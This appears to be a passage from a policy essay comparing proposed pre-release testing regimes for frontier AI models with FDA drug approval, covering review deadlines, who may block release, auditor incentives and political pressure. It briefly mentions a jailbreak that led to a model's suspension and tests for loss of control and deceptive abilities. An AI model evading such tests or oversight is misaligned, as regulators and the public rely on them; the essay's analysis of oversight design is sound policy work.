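For AI, the closest equivalent would be one test whose design the developer and the government agree on beforehand. Several groups tested Fable 5 before its launch, but the government suspended it after officials heard about Amazon's jailbreak. According to Sexton, those officials had not been involved in the tests. With an agreed test, officials would need significant new evidence to reopen the question.

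### Warp Speed for testing

Operation Warp Speed saved time by overlapping work and paying for things before anyone knew they would be needed. AI testers could also start early, on versions of a model still in training, and spend the final weeks checking only what has changed. Even without this early start, a 30-day review that overlaps with a developer's own 14 days of final checks would delay release by only 16 days. In the earlier example, where each day of delay causes 100 deaths, this reduces the deaths from 3,000 to 1,600 and the break-even probability of catastrophe from 0.6 to 0.32 percent.

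Public money would help most with slow, expensive tests whose results many companies could use, such as the laboratory trial with novices. Government could pay for a permanent laboratory with trained staff and a steady supply of volunteers, so that nobody has to set up a new trial for each model. It could also fund better tests for loss of control, which no single company has enough reason to pay for. This would address the critics' complaint without weakening any test, though some of the money would go to methods that fail.

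### The AI designs on offer

Congress and AI companies have made many proposals since May, and most resemble drug approval less than the phrase "FDA for AI" suggests.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would see their unredacted risk reports and publish a review, but developers could release a model without waiting for the evaluator.

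The framework lists several ways to block a model. In one, an agency could block a model only for specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger. In another, the agency would have to sue to block the model.

Anthropic later gave lawmakers a draft bill that would give the government a narrower power to block models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the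 department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Critics accuse the FDA of the opposite bias, giving too little weight to the harm of keeping drugs from patients, but the draft's approach is no more balanced.

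The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, sets a more balanced standard. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the size and likelihood of both. This is essentially the calculation that critics want the FDA to make, and it would require the law to count the harm that delay does to people. Government-licensed private auditors would assess the largest developers. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. As Sexton points out, nobody would have to approve each release beforehand.

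Sexton wants someone to make that decision. He proposes mandatory vetting by CAISI or licensed auditors, and a model that failed could not be released. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any block would be temporary and reversible where possible. But he sets no deadline for the review, and its question, "Is this model safe to release?", is very broad.

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, which Khan reviews, would make a CAISI test compulsory for the most capable models but give CAISI no power to block them. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

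Ball would regulate the company rather than each model. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he proposes that government license private auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety plan and how it uses AI to build better AI. He favors this partly because developers make many models, future models may change daily, and some dangers arise before release. Private auditors could also pay staff more than government does and might win the trust of other countries. Certification could be mandatory, or it could protect a company from some lawsuits. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, though he presented the proposal as his own.

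In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry pays for and a government agency supervises. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of their hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States.

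The least restrictive option is the published "report card" that Pethokoukis prefers to a "permission slip". Developers would not need approval to release a model, and customers, insurers and journalists would act on the test results.

| Design | What triggers a test | Who tests | Who can block release | Length of the wait | If the tester is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Computing power and company size | Developer and independent evaluator | An agency, possibly only through a court | None | Agency can act against the developer |
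| Third Way | Computing power and ability | CAISI or licensed auditors | The vetting body or the government | No set limit | Release waits |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release of a highly capable model | CAISI | Nobody | A limit set by law | Developer may release |
| Ball's private auditors | Being a leading developer | Licensed auditors | Nobody directly, but a developer could lose its certificate | None | Release goes ahead |
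| FINRA-style body | Release of a frontier model | Industry-funded body | The body, once review is mandatory | Up to 30 days | Not settled |
| Published report card | Release of a model | Developer or outsiders | Nobody | None | Release goes ahead |

### What should happen when the tester is late?

OpenAI's rule is a form of deemed approval, like the FDA's 60-day default from 1938 to 1962. The thalidomide case shows that the effect of such a rule depends heavily on details such as whether the reviewer can restart the clock. Frances Kelsey did not have proof that the drug was dangerous when the 60 days ran out. She repeatedly restarted the clock by telling the company that its application was incomplete, until reports of birth defects arrived. If the deadline had been firm, she would have had to let the drug through or refuse it on thin evidence.

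Khan argues that releasing a model because the regulator is busy "inverts the usual precautionary logic", since the rule protects people least when testers are overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. An extension does well in the earlier example, in which a catastrophe would kill a million people and a finished test has an even chance of preventing it, if we also assume that CAISI finishes only half its tests within 30 days.

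| Rule for late tests | Average delay | Chance that testing prevents a catastrophe | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer may release on day 30 | 30 days | 25% | 1.2% |
| One 30-day extension | 45 days | 50% | 0.9% |

The extension is the better rule here whenever testing is worthwhile, if the second 30 days are enough to finish the test and someone acts on the result. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer decides whether to act. Without a limit on extensions, the regulator could delay a model indefinitely, as critics fear.

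Deemed approval still applies at the start of human drug trials, which can begin if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days. That suits an early step that exposes a few dozen volunteers, and it would also suit a limited release of an AI model to vetted users. The case for making the developer wait for explicit approval is stronger when a model is about to reach everyone or when its weights will be public.

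### Do light rules grow heavier?

Opponents of even a modest AI test worry that it would grow into something much larger, and the FDA's history gives them some support. Between 1906 and 1962, Congress moved from regulating drugs already on sale to requiring the agency's approval for new ones. Carpenter argues in his history of the agency that its reviewers were asking about efficacy in the 1950s, before the law required it. The 1938 and 1962 laws both followed disasters, and an AI catastrophe would probably lead to stricter laws too.

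AI rules have grown much faster than drug rules did. In June the White House asked companies to share models voluntarily, and in September the companies signed an accord on outside audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the White House's Super Intelligence Force had told them to hire the auditors by the end of the month. Some supporters expect the rules to grow further. Hassabis would start with a voluntary scheme and later make it mandatory, and Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may one day need rules more like those for nuclear materials.

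Three bills now before Congress or in draft would let the government block dangerous models: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as full licensing, with approval required before release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, and Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

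But rules are sometimes loosened. In 1997 Congress allowed approval based on a single trial, and the FDA has introduced faster routes several times since 1992. Refusing a light rule also may not prevent a heavy one. Congress passed the 1962 law after thalidomide, a drug that the existing safety review had kept off the American market, so a country with no review might have reacted even more strongly. Hyperdimensional reports that people in AI policy spent years warning that a government with no plan would overreact when the risks appeared, which is roughly what Ball thinks happened in June.

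Lawmakers can make it harder for regulation to expand. The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* would let officials raise the thresholds for computing power and company size but not lower them, so they could exempt more companies but not cover new ones. But dangerous models are becoming cheaper to train, and Anthropic expects the computing power they need to fall, so a threshold that can only rise might miss them. Hashim makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's draft bill, which would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass a new law whenever the old one went out of date.

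One compromise would let the regulator update its tests but require it to give public notice, invite comments and state its reasons, as American agencies normally must when they make binding rules. These steps take time. Khan notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than a model is typically in use.

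### Who pays the tester?

Private auditors are faster to hire than civil servants, but they depend on the companies they judge. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to many bad securities from banks that paid them. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) cites this as a reason to prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, a long-established product tester with its own standards. Under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available".

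There is good evidence that a different arrangement helps. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

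Anthropic's framework suggests pooled funding and random assignment of well-rated evaluators, at least in high-stakes cases, but its October draft didn't require either. The FRONTIER Act would instead revoke an auditor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had already reported the problem and recommended a fix. That gives auditors a reason to be strict, perhaps too strict, since they would lose nothing by delaying a safe model. Critics blame the same incentive for the FDA's caution.

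Khan asks whether private auditors are necessary, since there are only about five frontier developers and government could do the work itself, keeping it close to the classified evidence. But a public body can also favour the industry. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's tests may be rigorous without being independent of the companies, and Khan warns that if developers help write CAISI's methods, those methods could end up reflecting what the developers want.

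### Keeping politics out

A government tester is more exposed to political pressure. Sexton points out that officials ordered the suspension of Fable 5 but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, and asks whether they wanted to punish Anthropic over its dispute with the Department of War. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government published neither its reasons nor its standard.

Private auditors offer only partial protection, since under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary would still decide whether to suspend a model. Judges are a stronger safeguard. Anthropic's framework would let the government sue to block a release and, in an emergency, impose a temporary block that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. Officials could then stop a dangerous model within hours but could not hold it back indefinitely by doing nothing. However, judges know little about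 AI and might defer to whichever side brought the better experts, which could favor companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars because they can afford very good ones.

### What each design gives up

The report card and Ball's audits avoid almost all the harm from delay, but neither can stop a particular release. A developer that ignored a bad result might lose only customers or its certificate. OpenAI's blueprint includes a limited wait but still leaves the decision to the developer. It therefore causes some of the delay of a gatekeeper without the main benefit, the power to block a release, although publishing the findings would embarrass a company that released a dangerous model.

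Anthropic's framework comes closer to satisfying both sides, because most models would face no wait and the worst could still be stopped. But evaluators would review risk reports only about every six months, so a developer might release one or two models between reviews. A FINRA-style body would test each model within 30 days but would depend on industry funding. Third Way's plan has the strongest check before release but does the least to limit delay, unless Congress adds a deadline and a short list of dangers.

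None of these designs combines all the drug reforms. A test that did might work as follows:

1. Testers start on near-final versions of the model, and fees from large developers pay for the work.
2. They look only for a few catastrophic abilities listed in law, and use results from allied countries where they can.
3. Vetted users, including hospitals and people who defend computer networks, get access during the review.
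4. The regulator has 30 days, plus one extension of 30 days if it explains what is unfinished.
5. It can block the model only by publishing a finding, with secret details removed, and the block lapses unless a court upholds it.
6. Slower studies continue after release, and permission expires if the developer doesn't complete them.

The longest routine wait would be 60 days, less than a tenth of the time many drugs spend in human trials. Critics who mainly object to slow reviews would have few remaining complaints. The test would still miss dangers that nobody had listed, and it would come too late to prevent harm from a developer's internal use. It would also not satisfy people who object to asking permission at all.
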